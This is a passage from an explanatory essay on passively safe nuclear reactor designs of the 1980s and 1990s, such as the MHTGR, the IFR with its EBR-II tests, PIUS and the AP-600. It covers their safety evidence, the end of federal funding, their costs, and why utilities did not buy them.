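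If the helium escapes and nobody inserts the control rods, the core heats up, and the higher temperature weakens the chain reaction until it stops. The graphite then conducts the decay heat outward, and the outside of the reactor radiates it away. The fuel gets hotter until heat escapes as fast as the core produces it, then slowly cools.

This works only if the core is small and has a very low power density. In a long cylinder that produces heat evenly, the steady difference in temperature between the centre and the edge is

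ΔT = qR² / 4k

where *q* is the heat produced per unit of volume, *R* is the radius and *k* measures how well the material conducts heat. Doubling the radius makes the difference four times as large. Weinberg and colleagues give the MHTGR a power density of 3 kilowatts per litre, compared with 100 for a pressurized water reactor. With the same radius and material, the denser core would have a temperature difference 33 times as great, and the fuel would melt long before it reached a steady state.

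The drawback is that the core must be much larger. A module producing 250 megawatts of heat, enough for about 100 megawatts of electricity, needs a core of about 83 cubic metres, compared with 2.5 cubic metres at the power density of a pressurized water reactor. The designers hoped to make up for this by building many identical modules in factories and using ordinary commercial equipment in the rest of the plant. The appendix from the National Academies describes the engineers' task as making a safe reactor economical, the reverse of the usual task.

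The strongest evidence came from the AVR, an experimental pebble-bed reactor at Jülich, Germany, that produced 15 megawatts of electricity and had been running since the late 1960s. Its operators subjected it to various disturbances, and German researchers tested loss-of-coolant events and compared the results with computer models. Weinberg and colleagues considered the scientific principles proven and thought the open questions were mainly commercial.

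A 40-megawatt gas-cooled plant in Pennsylvania ran successfully from 1967 to 1974, but the 330-megawatt Fort St. Vrain plant in Colorado broke down repeatedly. Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer who championed small gas-cooled reactors, blamed Fort St. Vrain's size, which required complicated cooling systems. Even Robert Pollard of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who wanted every American nuclear plant shut, told Time that the MHTGR was a "much better idea than current reactors".

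The design still had weak points. If an earthquake, explosion or attack broke open the reactor, air could get in and the hot fuel could burn. The case for safety also depended entirely on the coatings, so the manufacturer had to make billions of tiny particles with hardly any defects.

### The Integral Fast Reactor and the tests of April 1986

Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory near Chicago, took a third approach. Its Integral Fast Reactor, or IFR, used liquid sodium as coolant and had no moderator, so the neutrons stayed fast. "Integral" referred to a fuel plant on the same site that would turn spent fuel into new fuel. General Electric designed the commercial version, PRISM, as 155-megawatt modules, with nine making up a plant of about 1,400 megawatts.

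The core, pumps and heat exchanger sit in a large pool of sodium. Sodium boils at about 900°C, some 400 degrees above the normal operating temperature, so the pool doesn't need high pressure and can absorb a lot of heat. If the core gets too hot, the fuel, sodium and steel expand. The uranium atoms move further apart and more neutrons escape, which weakens the chain reaction.

The fuel is a metal alloy rather than the usual oxide, which affects how readily the reactor shuts down. Engineers use "reactivity", measured in dollars and cents, to describe effects that strengthen or weaken a chain reaction. Argonne's experimental reactor in Idaho, EBR-II, lost 30 cents of reactivity as it warmed up from zero to full power. If the power drops, the fuel cools and the reactor regains those 30 cents, which tends to keep the reaction going. Something else has to cancel that gain before the reactor will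 shut down.

In EBR-II, hotter incoming sodium could stop the reaction. Each extra degree Fahrenheit removed 0.4 cents of reactivity, so a rise of 75°F (about 42°C) removed the 30 cents needed. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and gets much hotter inside, especially in large reactors. It therefore gives back more reactivity as it cools, so the coolant has to get hotter before the reaction stops.

On 3 April 1986, about three weeks before the Chernobyl accident, Argonne tested this at full power on EBR-II, which produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and about 20 megawatts of electricity. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes two tests that day, each simulating a serious accident in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down.

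The first test simulated a blackout. The team bypassed the automatic shutdowns that respond to a loss of coolant flow, then cut the electricity to the main pumps. The pumps slowed to a stop over about 95 seconds, leaving natural circulation and a small battery-powered auxiliary pump to move the coolant. At first the flow fell faster than the reactor's power, so the core got hotter. Then thermal expansion brought the power down, and the temperature fell back towards its normal level. It had settled there within ten minutes, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Passively safe reactors rely on nature to keep them cool* (2002).

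Before the test, Planchon and colleagues calculated that the metal around the hottest fuel might reach 802°C, allowing for uncertainties, well above the usual 715°C limit for more common upsets. To justify a higher limit, they had heated fuel in furnaces and run one fuel assembly in the reactor at high temperature until it leaked. The leak released only some gas and did little harm. The core temperatures measured during the test agreed well with the team's central prediction.

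Later that day the operators brought EBR-II back to full power for the second test. They cut off the reactor's means of getting rid of heat by stopping the flow of sodium to the steam generator and keeping the backup coolers from opening. The heat stayed in the pool and warmed the sodium entering the core. By the time that sodium was about 42°C hotter, the chain reaction had shut down, as calculated. The top of the core never got hotter than it had been at full power. Neither test damaged the core or the plant.

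The team kept some shutdown protection in both tests. In the first, a special backup would have dropped the control rods if the core had become too hot, but it never had to. In the second, Planchon and colleagues write, the normal shutdown systems still protected the reactor. Accounts of these tests sometimes exaggerate how much protection the team removed. Argonne's 2002 article, for example, states that the automatic shutdown features were disabled in both.

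The first test also depended on an engineered feature. The team had modified the pump drives so that heavy rotating machinery would keep the pumps turning for longer. With the pumps slowing over 300 seconds instead of 95, the highest predicted temperature was only 672°C. If the pumps had stopped much faster while the reactor was at high power, the control rods would have been needed. The team also disconnected the motors that move the rods, because a rod pulled out by mistake could have overwhelmed the effect of thermal expansion.

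Tests had therefore shown that EBR-II, a working reactor, could survive two particular accidents at full power. PIUS was never tested this way. Other hazards remained, since sodium burns in air. The National Academies appendix warned that losing the sodium, for example in an earthquake, "could produce a major disaster".

### Ten designs compared

By the end of the 1980s, the American government and industry had many advanced reactor designs to choose from. A National Research Council committee compared ten of them in its 1992 survey. It chose the criteria it thought mattered most for future plants, such as safety and cost, and invited the manufacturers to present their designs.

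| Design | Developer | Coolant | Electrical output (MW) | Passive removal of decay heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | General Electric | Water | 1,350 | No |
| APWR-1300 | Westinghouse | Water | 1,350 | No |
| System 80+ | Combustion Engineering | Water | 1,300 | No |
| AP-600 | Westinghouse | Water | 615 | Yes |
| SBWR | General Electric | Water | 600 | Yes |
| CANDU 3 | Atomic Energy of Canada | Heavy water | 450 | Yes, under development |
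| SIR | Combustion Engineering | Water | 320 per module | Yes |
| MHTGR | General Atomics | Helium | 134 per module | Yes |
| PIUS | ABB Atom | Water | 640 | Yes |
| PRISM | General Electric | Sodium | 155 per module | Yes |

*As described by the developers to the National Research Council.*

The first three were improved versions of existing light water reactors. The SBWR was a smaller light water reactor with passive emergency cooling, like the AP-600. PIUS, the MHTGR and PRISM departed most from what utilities already knew.

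The committee warned that it had not independently verified everything the manufacturers told it. This is a serious limitation because some of these designs existed only on paper and their developers wanted funding or orders. One of the requirements utilities had written for advanced light water reactors was that the design should need no prototype, but Weinberg and colleagues had thought a prototype essential for both PIUS and the MHTGR.

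### Why the government stopped paying

The MHTGR and the IFR depended on federal money, and in 1994 the Clinton administration proposed to end both programmes. One reason for ending both, according to a draft five-year plan by the Department of Energy (1994), was that the department wanted to limit reactor research to advanced light water reactors, which were closer to the market. The plan called for $186 million of federal spending on these reactors from 1994 to 1998.

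By then the government had spent more than $900 million on gas-cooled reactors. The department's studies had found that the MHTGR would not be economical with the steam turbine originally planned. A gas-turbine version looked better, but just completing a preliminary design by 1999 would cost about $800 million more. The government had also given up plans for a related reactor to make material for nuclear weapons, which left the gas-cooled programme without a partner project. The plan also cited the 1992 comparison, which had concluded that the market for gas-cooled reactors was small.

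There was also a technical problem, because the coatings on American fuel had performed about 100 times worse in recent tests than the design required. The National Academies appendix had earlier reported a hundredfold improvement in such fuel's ability to hold its radioactive contents, and had credited the German programme with bringing it to that standard. Coated fuel may have been a sound idea, but the American programme had not shown that it could make particles good enough for its own reactor.

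Congress funded the gas-cooled programme for another year and then cancelled it in 1995. General Atomics had put in about $1 billion of its own money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Falling Federal Support Dims Nuclear Industry's Future* (1995). The Energy Department's head of nuclear energy told Congress that 30 years of federal funding had been "without tangible benefit". China later built a gas-cooled pebble-bed plant based on the German approach.

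The IFR met a different objection, which was that it would recycle plutonium as fuel. In September 1993 a presidential directive stated that the United States did not encourage civilian use of plutonium, because it can also be used in nuclear weapons. The Energy Department therefore judged the programme inconsistent with the policy.

Supporters argued that the IFR could burn plutonium from dismantled warheads and from the spent fuel of other reactors. They also argued that its recycling process would make plutonium harder to steal or divert than older methods did, and that having the fuel plant next to the reactor would avoid shipping fuel long distances.

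Congress's technical advisers, however, thought the system's resistance to misuse would depend more on inspections and on who owned it than on the technology. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Options for the Advanced Liquid Metal Reactor* (1994) pointed out that an owner with the right skills could convert a reactor that consumed plutonium into one that produced it, and that the shielded rooms used for recycling could help someone purify plutonium for a bomb.

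One hypothetical system for burning surplus weapons plutonium would need to recycle its fuel about every two years for 50 years to destroy two-thirds of the plutonium. Quicker methods could make the plutonium about as hard to use as that in ordinary spent fuel. This was a strong argument against using the IFR to dispose of old warheads, but a weaker one against using it to generate power. None of this concerned whether the reactor would melt, so the success at EBR-II could not settle the dispute.

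The House and Senate disagreed over cancelling the programme. *Nuclear Pork Barrel — 2*, published by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that opposed the programme, reports that the House voted by a wide margin to end it. On 30 June 1994 the Senate voted 52 to 46 to set aside an amendment by Senator John Kerry that would have done the same. The two chambers had to negotiate, and the programme ended that year despite the efforts of Idaho's members of Congress.

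Saving money quickly can't have been the main aim. The department had estimated the IFR's research and development at about $30 million for 1994, but it expected closing Argonne's Idaho facilities to cost $379 million over five years. Concern about proliferation doesn't fully explain the cuts either, since the gas-cooled programme was cut as well. The preference for designs close to the market hurt both programmes.

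EBR-II shut down for good in 1994, after 30 years. By 1998 the Energy Department was spending almost nothing on reactor research, apart from about $12 million for university reactors, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023).

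## Were those reactors really safer?

When Congress stopped paying for the reactors of the 1980s, nobody knew for certain that they were safer overall, or by how much, though people often describe them as safer designs that lost to a more dangerous one. The National Research Council committee that surveyed ten designs in 1992 concluded that it could make no meaningful quantitative comparison of their safety. It expected all ten to be safer than existing plants if they met their design goals, but warned that relying on passive features "does not, of itself, ensure greater safety", because earthquakes, design errors and manufacturing defects could still defeat them.

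### The manufacturers' estimates

Engineers usually measure reactor safety by core damage frequency, the chance per year of an accident that damages the fuel. To estimate it, they list the events that might start an accident, work out which equipment failures would then let the core overheat, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and each of its two diesel generators fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, the frequency of losing all power is 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50, or 2 in 100,000 per year. If a shared fault, such as a flooded basement, also disables both generators one time in 500, the frequency rises sixfold, to 12 in 100,000 per year.

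The result therefore depends on good failure data, and there was very little for the new designs. The committee had only partial designs and preliminary risk studies.

| Design | Passive removal of decay heat | Estimated core damage accidents per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| System 80+ | No | 0.6 |
| ABWR | No | Under 1 |
| AP-600 | Yes | 1 to 4 |
| SIR | Yes | 0.6 |
| MHTGR | Yes | No fuel failures in accidents down to 0.01 |
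| PIUS | Yes | No credible accident found |
| PRISM | Yes | Not yet determined |

*Manufacturers' estimates, as given to the National Research Council. They leave out earthquakes and floods.*

System 80+, a large conventional reactor with extra pumps, had a lower estimate than the passive AP-600. A manufacturer could therefore also reach a very low estimate by adding safeguards, though this doesn't prove that System 80+ was safer. Leaving out earthquakes and floods probably made the conventional designs look safer than they were, because these events can knock out normal and backup power together. That happened at Fukushima in 2011, and three reactors melted down.

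Operating experience could not settle the question either. If a type of reactor runs for *n* reactor-years without core damage, we can be 95 percent confident only that the true frequency is below about 3/*n*. American utilities wanted new light water reactors to have fewer than one core damage accident in 100,000 reactor-years. Confirming that would take 300,000 accident-free reactor-years, or 600 years with 500 reactors running.

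Intrinsic and passive safety have an advantage here because engineers can test the physical effects directly, by cutting off a reactor's cooling and watching what happens. Argonne did this with EBR-II in 1986, and others have since done it with gas-cooled reactors.

### Cutting off the cooling

The largest reactors to go through such a test are the two at the HTR-PM, a pebble-bed plant at Shidao Bay in China. Each is designed to produce 250 megawatts of heat. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* puts their power density at about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre, a thirtieth of that in a pressurized water reactor.

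In August and September 2023, researchers from Tsinghua University tested the two reactors in turn at 200 megawatts. They cut power to the helium blowers and to the pumps that supply the steam generators, and sealed off the steam generators. The decay heat could then escape only through the graphite and the vessel wall. Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that temperatures peaked at around 900°C, well below the fuel's limit of 1,620°C, then fell and levelled off. The researchers monitored them for 50 hours. They described the result in the journal *Joule* in July 2024 as the first demonstration of inherent safety at commercial scale.

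The test was easier than that description suggests. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, explains that control rods shut the reactors down at the start and that the team controlled the helium pressure to protect the equipment. The reactors were also running at 80 percent of their design power. GRS follows the IAEA's old advice and calls the HTR-PM a reactor with inherently safe characteristics, not an inherently safe reactor.

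On 27 March 2024 the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) ran its HTTR research reactor at its full power of 30 megawatts of heat, then stopped all the helium circulators and deliberately did not insert the control rods. JAEA's *Experiment to Demonstrate That HTGR Stabilizes the Safety State* (2025) reports that the rising temperature cut the power to nearly zero within 15 minutes.

About 14 hours into the test, the chain reaction restarted by itself because the core had cooled and there was less xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The power settled at 1.2 percent, about 360 kilowatts, and JAEA calculated that the fuel stabilised at about 800°C. The reactor was still running, so someone would eventually have had to insert the rods. The team had also switched off the cooling around the vessel in a 2022 test, but only at 30 percent power, according to JAEA's *Results of safety demonstration tests*.

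Neither the Chinese nor the Japanese tests covered a loss of helium. Under pressure, helium circulates by natural convection and spreads heat through the core even with the blowers off. Idaho National Laboratory summarises 2018 calculations for the HTR-PM in which the hottest fuel reaches about 1,140°C after 5 hours if the pressure holds. If a pipe breaks and the helium escapes within a minute, it reaches about 1,480°C after 30 hours, only 140 degrees below the limit.

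German researchers did simulate a rapid loss of helium in the AVR in the late 1980s, and the reactor came through safely, but it produced only 46 megawatts of heat. The AVR also gives reason for caution about calculated temperatures. *The checkered operational history of high-temperature gas-cooled reactors* (Ramana, 2016) describes a test in which operators added special pebbles to record how hot the core became. About a fifth of them had exceeded 1,280°C, over 300 degrees more than the system was designed for. An error that large would be more than twice the HTR-PM's calculated margin. The HTR-PM calculations may be much better, though, because the AVR was an early reactor that ran unusually hot.

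### New coolants, new hazards

Sodium coolant can catch fire if it leaks. France's Superphénix, a 1,200-megawatt sodium-cooled plant, had to curtail operation after a 1987 sodium leak in a vessel for storing used fuel.

PRISM, the commercial version of the Integral Fast Reactor, had another problem. It had a positive void coefficient, which means that the chain reaction strengthens when coolant boils or drains away. In a typical light water reactor the coefficient is negative, because losing water weakens the reaction. In a fast reactor, sodium slows neutrons slightly, so when it boils, the neutrons stay faster and produce more new neutrons on average, which strengthens the reaction. More neutrons also escape from the core, which weakens it, but in PRISM the strengthening effect was larger. Boiling could therefore raise the power, which would boil more sodium.

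The National Research Council traced this to the shape of the core. General Electric wanted to build the vessel in a factory and ship it by rail, so the core had to be narrower and taller. A wider, flatter core would let more neutrons escape and could remove the problem, but workers would have to build the vessel on site. The designers instead added stops to limit how much the control rods could strengthen the reaction. The tests on EBR-II had shown that thermal expansion can shut down a small sodium-cooled reactor before the sodium boils. The void coefficient would matter in an accident too severe for thermal expansion to prevent boiling.

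Gas-cooled reactors can't have a sodium fire, but air or water can get into the core and corrode the hot graphite. Water also strengthens the chain reaction. GRS considers serious early damage from air unlikely because it would take two leaks at once, which would let air flow through the core as if up a chimney. Water is a concern in the HTR-PM because the steam generator runs at a higher pressure than the reactor. The designers placed the generator below the core and made it possible to isolate and depressurize it.

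The coated fuel matters more because these reactors lack the pressure-tight containment of a light water reactor. The US Department of Energy argued that the MHTGR was so safe that nothing more could meaningfully reduce the public risk at reasonable cost. The 1992 committee was not convinced. The department itself planned a containment for the version that would make material for nuclear weapons. It explained the difference mainly by saying that it had to settle that version's design before it finished testing the fuel, whereas the commercial design could wait.

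Three decades later, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists raised many of the same objections in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021). He argues that nobody has shown that manufacturers can consistently make the coated fuel to the required standard. In a recent irradiation test in Idaho, the fuel began to release so much radioactive material that the test had to end early. He also argues that designers cannot fully eliminate a positive void coefficient from a commercial-scale sodium reactor. Molten salt reactors, whose fuel also cannot melt down in the usual sense, would constantly give off radioactive gases that the plant would have to trap and store.

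Developers and the Energy Department are more optimistic. In 2017 the department judged sodium-cooled and gas-cooled reactors mature enough for commercial demonstration without more prototypes. X-energy, an American company developing a pebble-bed reactor, points to more than 70 years of research and experience with the technology. The Chinese tests, which came after Lyman's assessment, address some of the doubts about cooling but not those about fuel quality or leaks of air and water.

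Lyman had to rely mostly on qualitative judgement, because no safety studies of these reactors were as rigorous as those for light water reactors. That had changed little since 1992. Lyman makes a fairly strong case that sodium brings serious hazards of its own. For gas-cooled reactors, Lyman concludes that much more testing is needed to tell whether they are significantly safer, which leaves open the possibility that they are.

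### What happened at the plants that ran

Operating records show what can go wrong outside a planned test. Ramana's review covers four gas-cooled reactors that supplied electricity to the grid. A plant's load factor is the electricity it generated as a share of what it could have generated by always running at full power.

| Plant | Country | Electrical output (MW) | Load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
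| AVR | Germany | 15 | 62% |
| Peach Bottom 1 | United States | 40 | 56–58% (1973–74 only) |
| Fort St. Vrain | United States | 330 | 15.2% |
| THTR-300 | Germany | 300 | 41.3% |

*Load factors reported by Ramana from the IAEA's reactor database.*

Fort St. Vrain averaged only about 50 megawatts over its commercial life. When its owner decided to close it, the New York Times ran the headline "Safest Reactor Is Closing Because It Rarely Runs". Oak Ridge National Laboratory counted 279 unusual events there between 1981 and 1989, and 29 of them involved water getting in or moisture detectors failing. Moisture damaged the control rod drives and the backup shutdown system. On 23 June 1984, six pairs of control rods did not go all the way in when the reactor received a signal to shut down.

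The THTR-300 was a pebble-bed reactor. Its control rods pushed directly into the pebbles and broke many of them, and Ramana reports that a broken pebble probably jammed a fuel pipe in 1985. The pebbles also produced about 16 kilograms of graphite dust per year at full power. At least one attempt to clear the dust released a small amount of radioactive material beyond the site. In 1988, inspectors found broken bolts and other damaged parts in a hot-gas duct. The owners could not get the federal and state governments to take on more of the financial risk, and the plant never restarted.

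Even the smaller reactors had more trouble than their reputations suggest. In 1978 a leaking steam generator let about 27 tons of water into the AVR, and repairs took 15 months. At Peach Bottom, operators found 78 failed fuel elements in October 1969 and replaced the whole core with a new fuel design, which worked better.

The records of Fort St. Vrain and the THTR-300 are evidence that helium, graphite and coated fuel caused faults that designers had not expected, some of them in safety equipment. They provide little evidence about whether the MHTGR's small core would have survived a loss of cooling, because both reactors were older and larger designs. None of the events Ramana describes was a core melt, and a low load factor is not evidence that a reactor would release much radioactivity in an accident.

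### The competition got safer too

Existing light water reactors were improving while engineers worked on the alternatives. Weinberg and colleagues estimated that changes since Three Mile Island had made a core melt three to six times less likely. If they were right, a plant that just met the proposed goal of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year would have had a 3 to 6 in 10,000 chance before the changes.

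As light water reactors improve, a safer rival has less risk left to remove. Over 60 years, a reactor at the old rate has roughly a 2 to 4 percent chance of a core melt. Meeting the goal of 1 in 10,000 per year cuts that to 0.6 percent, and meeting the utilities' requirement for new light water designs cuts it to 0.06 percent. If these estimates are right, even a perfect reactor would lower the risk by only 0.06 percentage points compared with a light water reactor that meets the utilities' requirement.

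Some of the gains came from making the design itself more forgiving. Westinghouse lowered the power density of its APWR-1300 by 15 to 20 percent. General Electric moved the ABWR's circulation pumps inside the vessel, which halved the welds in the main pressure boundary and removed the large openings below the core, making it harder for a leak to uncover the fuel. Westinghouse also used passive cooling in a light water reactor, the AP-600, which it developed into the larger AP1000, the first of which began producing power in China in 2018. Lyman argues that nearly all the innovations advertised by developers of other reactors can be used in light water designs.

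Fukushima is a reason not to trust the estimates for light water reactors too much, and Lyman still considers existing plants far too vulnerable to that kind of accident. Better protection against losing power and cooling would have been worth having, and there is good evidence that the new reactors could provide it. But in 1990 that evidence came from experimental reactors producing 20 megawatts of electricity or less, and PIUS had only an electrically heated test loop. Nobody had shown that any of these designs would be safer, with every hazard counted, than an improved light water reactor of the same period.

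## Why would utilities not pay for them?

A utility that chose one of the more unusual reactors in the early 1990s would probably have paid extra for safety that nobody could measure. The best evidence on price is the National Research Council's 1992 survey, which compared the manufacturers' cost estimates with those of the utilities' research body.

### What the designs would have cost

Small cores with low power density are easy to cool, but they need large vessels and buildings relative to the power they produce. Some costs, such as those of a control room, a licence and security guards, also hardly depend on a plant's size, so they are higher per unit of output at a small plant.

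Engineers often estimate the effect of size with a rough rule borrowed from chemical plants, in which cost *C* rises with output *P* to the power 0.6:

C₂ / C₁ = (P₂ / P₁)^0.6

By this rule, a 600-megawatt plant costs 63 percent as much as a 1,300-megawatt one but produces 46 percent as much power, so each kilowatt costs 36 percent more. Designers of small reactors hoped to offset this by building parts in factories and leaving equipment out. Westinghouse expected the AP-600 to need 75 percent less piping in its nuclear part and half the volume of earthquake-resistant building, compared with a conventional plant of the same size.

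The table gives overnight costs, which are construction costs without interest, as if the plant were built at once. The utilities' estimates come from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities fund. EPRI estimated costs for broad classes of reactor and had no figure for PIUS.

| Design | Output per reactor (MW) | Manufacturer's overnight cost ($/kW) | EPRI's overnight cost for the class ($/kW) | Manufacturer's generating cost (cents/kWh) |
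|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 1,350 | 940–1,190 | 1,300 | 3.0–3.3 |
| AP-600 | 615 | 1,300 | 1,475 | 3.9 |
| PIUS | 640 | 1,400 | – | 4.0 |
| MHTGR | 134 | 2,000 | 1,725 | 5.2 |
| PRISM | 155 | 1,000–1,375 | 1,725 | 3.1–5.1 |

*Figures from the National Research Council, in 1989 dollars, except that EPRI's estimates and those for the MHTGR are in 1988 dollars. Generating costs leave out the management of spent fuel.*

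The committee trusted EPRI's cost estimates more than the manufacturers'. EPRI put costs for the AP-600's class only 13 percent above those of large conventional plants. That is much less than the rule of thumb predicts, so EPRI evidently expected simpler equipment to offset much of the added cost of small size. It put costs for gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors 33 percent above those of the large plants.

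If a utility pays its lenders and shareholders 10 percent of the construction cost each year and the plant runs 90 percent of the time, the extra $425 per kilowatt for a gas or sodium reactor adds 0.54 cents to each kilowatt-hour. EPRI also expected these reactors to cost more to operate, which adds about 0.22 cents. The total premium is about three-quarters of a cent per kilowatt-hour, before any difference in fuel costs. By comparison, the ABWR's maker hoped to produce electricity for little more than three cents per kilowatt-hour. Utilities wanted a new nuclear plant to be 10 percent cheaper than the alternatives after ten years, and this premium could easily eliminate that advantage.

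EPRI thought the true costs could be 30 percent lower or 80 percent higher than these estimates, so a plant estimated at $1,300 per kilowatt might cost anywhere from $910 to $2,340. The ranges for the different classes overlap almost completely. The MHTGR's designers were also changing their reactor to make it cheaper. A 1990 version raised the output of four modules from 538 to as much as 692 megawatts, and the Department of Energy reported that the revised design could compete with the AP-600.

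The committee still expected little demand for the most unusual designs. It saw no near-term American market for PIUS and rated the MHTGR's prospects as low. It judged that PRISM's safety features were not important to the design's early market prospects. It thought PRISM might sell if uranium became scarce, because the reactor could breed its own fuel.

The same committee named safety and cost as the two most important characteristics of a future reactor, but every manufacturer said its design would meet the utilities' safety target, and none could prove that it would beat the target by more than its rivals. Safety was a requirement, so a buyer choosing among designs that all appeared to meet it would look at the price.

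### How the AP-600 became the AP1000

The AP-600 got further than any other American passive design of its generation, but nobody ordered one. The NRC certified it on 16 December 1999, after an eight-year review (Winters, Corletti and Hayashi, 2003, *Study of Cost Effective Large Advanced Pressurized Water Reactors*).

The customers had set the plant's size. Kintner, who chaired the utilities' committee, told the National Research Council that 600 megawatts was "more or less arbitrary". Some utilities had said a smaller plant would suit them better, and the planners also wanted to keep the passive design from competing directly with the large conventional ones. Kintner added that gravity could probably remove the decay heat from passive plants of 900 to 1,000 megawatts.

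Small plants usually produce more expensive electricity than large ones, but Westinghouse was confident that a simple design could avoid this. *Westinghouse AP600 Advanced Nuclear Plant Design*, which Gangloff wrote for the company, claimed that the reactor "defies assumptions about economies of scale" and could compete with the largest nuclear and coal plants. But Westinghouse's own cost estimate was 4.1 to 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, which was too expensive for the American market by the end of the 1990s.

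In March 2001, Mike Corletti of Westinghouse told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety advisers that the AP-600 had met its 1988 cost goal of about $1,500 per kilowatt, but that this was no longer low enough (transcript in *Thermal-Hydraulic Phenomena*, 2001). States had begun to deregulate electricity, so generating companies had to compete on price, and the new goal was $900 to $1,000. Westinghouse and the rest of the industry had spent more than $400 million on the AP-600, so the company decided to get more power out of the same building instead of starting again.

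The AP1000 was meant to produce electricity for about 3.0 to 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If both reactors had hit their cost goals, the larger one would have cost about a fifth more in total and produced about 80 percent more electricity.

| | AP-600 | AP1000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat output (MW) | 1,933 | 3,400 | +76% |
| Fuel assemblies | 145 | 157 | +8% |
| Heat removed by the passive decay-heat exchanger | 100% | 172% | +72% |
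| Water in the tank above the core (m³) | 2,110 | 2,230 | +6% |
| Water on top of the containment (m³) | 2,200 | 3,030 | +38% |
| Height of the containment (m) | 58 | 66 | +13% |
| Diameter of the containment (m) | 40 | 40 | None |

*Compiled from Winters and colleagues and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, with volumes and lengths converted to metric units.*

The AP1000 kept all the AP-600's passive systems, which rely on gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas. Its operators still don't need to act for 72 hours after an accident. Westinghouse widened pipes and enlarged valves and heat exchangers to carry the extra heat. Winters and colleagues report a calculated core damage frequency of around 1.7 in 10 million per year, about the same as the AP-600's.

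Westinghouse gave up the AP-600's low power density when it redesigned the reactor. It added only 12 fuel assemblies and lengthened the fuel from 12 feet to 14, so each foot of fuel has to produce about 40 percent more heat than in the AP-600. That is roughly the level in V.C. Summer, a conventional plant that was already running in South Carolina.

The operators have less time as a result. Gangloff calculated that the tank above the AP-600's core could absorb decay heat for about two hours before the water boiled. The AP1000's tank has 6 percent more water for 76 percent more power, so it would start to boil in a little over an hour. Boiling need not be dangerous, because the steam condenses on the steel containment and drains back into the tank. But the AP1000 depends more than the AP-600 on that circulation working.

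Westinghouse kept the safety features that saved money. Passive cooling let it leave out emergency diesel generators built to safety standards, along with their fuel tanks, pumps and earthquake-resistant buildings. Low power density saved nothing comparable, and raising it brought in more revenue from the same structure. An MIT study reported in World Nuclear News' *AP1000 remains attractive option for US market, says MIT* later found that the AP1000 needs less concrete and steel per megawatt than leading large and small competitors. The AP-600 was therefore uncompetitive mainly because of its small output, not because of its passive safety.

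### Who benefits when a reactor is safer

A utility considering a safer reactor counts its own losses from an accident, but most of the harm could fall on other people. The invented example below assumes that a core melt costs the owner $3 billion and everyone else $200 billion. The AP-600's accident frequency is Westinghouse's estimate. Gangloff gives 5 in 100,000 per year as typical of existing plants, and the utilities required 1 in 100,000 for new ones.

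| AP-600 compared with | Value of the extra safety to the owner, per year | Value to everyone else, per year |
|---|---|---|
| A typical existing plant | $150,000 | $10 million |
| A new conventional plant that just meets the requirement | $30,000 | $2 million |

*Each figure is the reduction in yearly accident risk multiplied by the assumed loss.*

At EPRI's prices, a 600-megawatt passive plant costs $105 million more than the same capacity in a large conventional plant, or $10.5 million a year at the 10 percent charge used above. The owner gets back less than 2 percent of that through fewer accidents. If everyone's losses count, the extra safety is worth about what it costs when the alternative is as risky as an existing plant, but less than it costs when the alternative is an improved conventional plant.

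That last result assumes the risk estimates are right. If the improved conventional plant were ten times as likely to melt down as its designers calculated, the AP-600 would save other people about $20 million a year and be well worth its price, but the utility would still have almost no financial reason to buy it.

American law weakens the incentive further. The Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957, limits what a reactor's owner must pay the public after an accident and spreads much of the bill across the industry. Resources' *High costs lower demand plague US nuclear industry* explains how this worked in 1987. After an accident at any privately run reactor, plant owners across the country would have had to pay $5 million for each reactor they owned, or roughly $500 million in total for about 100 reactors. Congress has since raised the amount a great deal.

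Under this arrangement, a utility with the safest reactor in the country would owe the same $5 million after another utility's accident as a utility with the most dangerous one, so buying a safer design would do little to reduce its liability. Supporters in the industry argued that the arrangement made every company responsible for the others, and it does give utilities a reason to watch one another.

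The cap doesn't protect an owner from losing the plant. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* says the Three Mile Island accident injured nobody, but the accident destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for only about three months.

But utilities had cheaper ways to avoid core damage accidents than buying a new type of reactor. The American Physical Society, the professional body for American physicists, described an index that the NRC calculated from near misses at operating plants. By that index, the estimated rate of core damage accidents fell from 300 per 100,000 reactor-years in 1969–79 to fewer than 5 in 1986–91. The society attributed much of this improvement to better operator training and control room instruments.

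A safer design might also have helped a utility get permission to operate. On Long Island in the 1980s, local opposition kept the finished Shoreham plant from opening, and its owner had to dismantle it. Westinghouse hoped the AP-600 would be safe enough to need no emergency planning beyond the site boundary, and the National Research Council thought a similar concession could make the MHTGR more competitive. Easier approval could have been worth far more to a utility than the small reduction in its accident losses. But the utility would have had to buy the reactor before finding out whether regulators and neighbours agreed that it was safe enough.

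### The first buyer's problem

In a June 1953 memo, Hyman Rickover, who was developing the Navy's reactors, argued that people making decisions on atomic power heard conflicting advice because of a failure to distinguish academic reactors from practical ones (Rickover 1953, *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo*). He described an academic reactor as simple, small, cheap and quick to build, with very little development needed, and said it exists only as a study. A practical reactor, he wrote, is under construction, behind schedule, large, complicated and very expensive, and it needs an immense amount of work on apparently trivial problems, especially corrosion.

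Rickover used fuel as his example. Paper designs assumed that a ton of uranium would yield at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat, but no such fuel had exceeded 4,000. Eight years of work had also failed to produce a satisfactory metal covering for fuel in water at 200°F, let alone at the 600°F the designs required. He said that people building real reactors "speak less and worry more", while those with paper reactors speak confidently because they have not yet met such difficulties.

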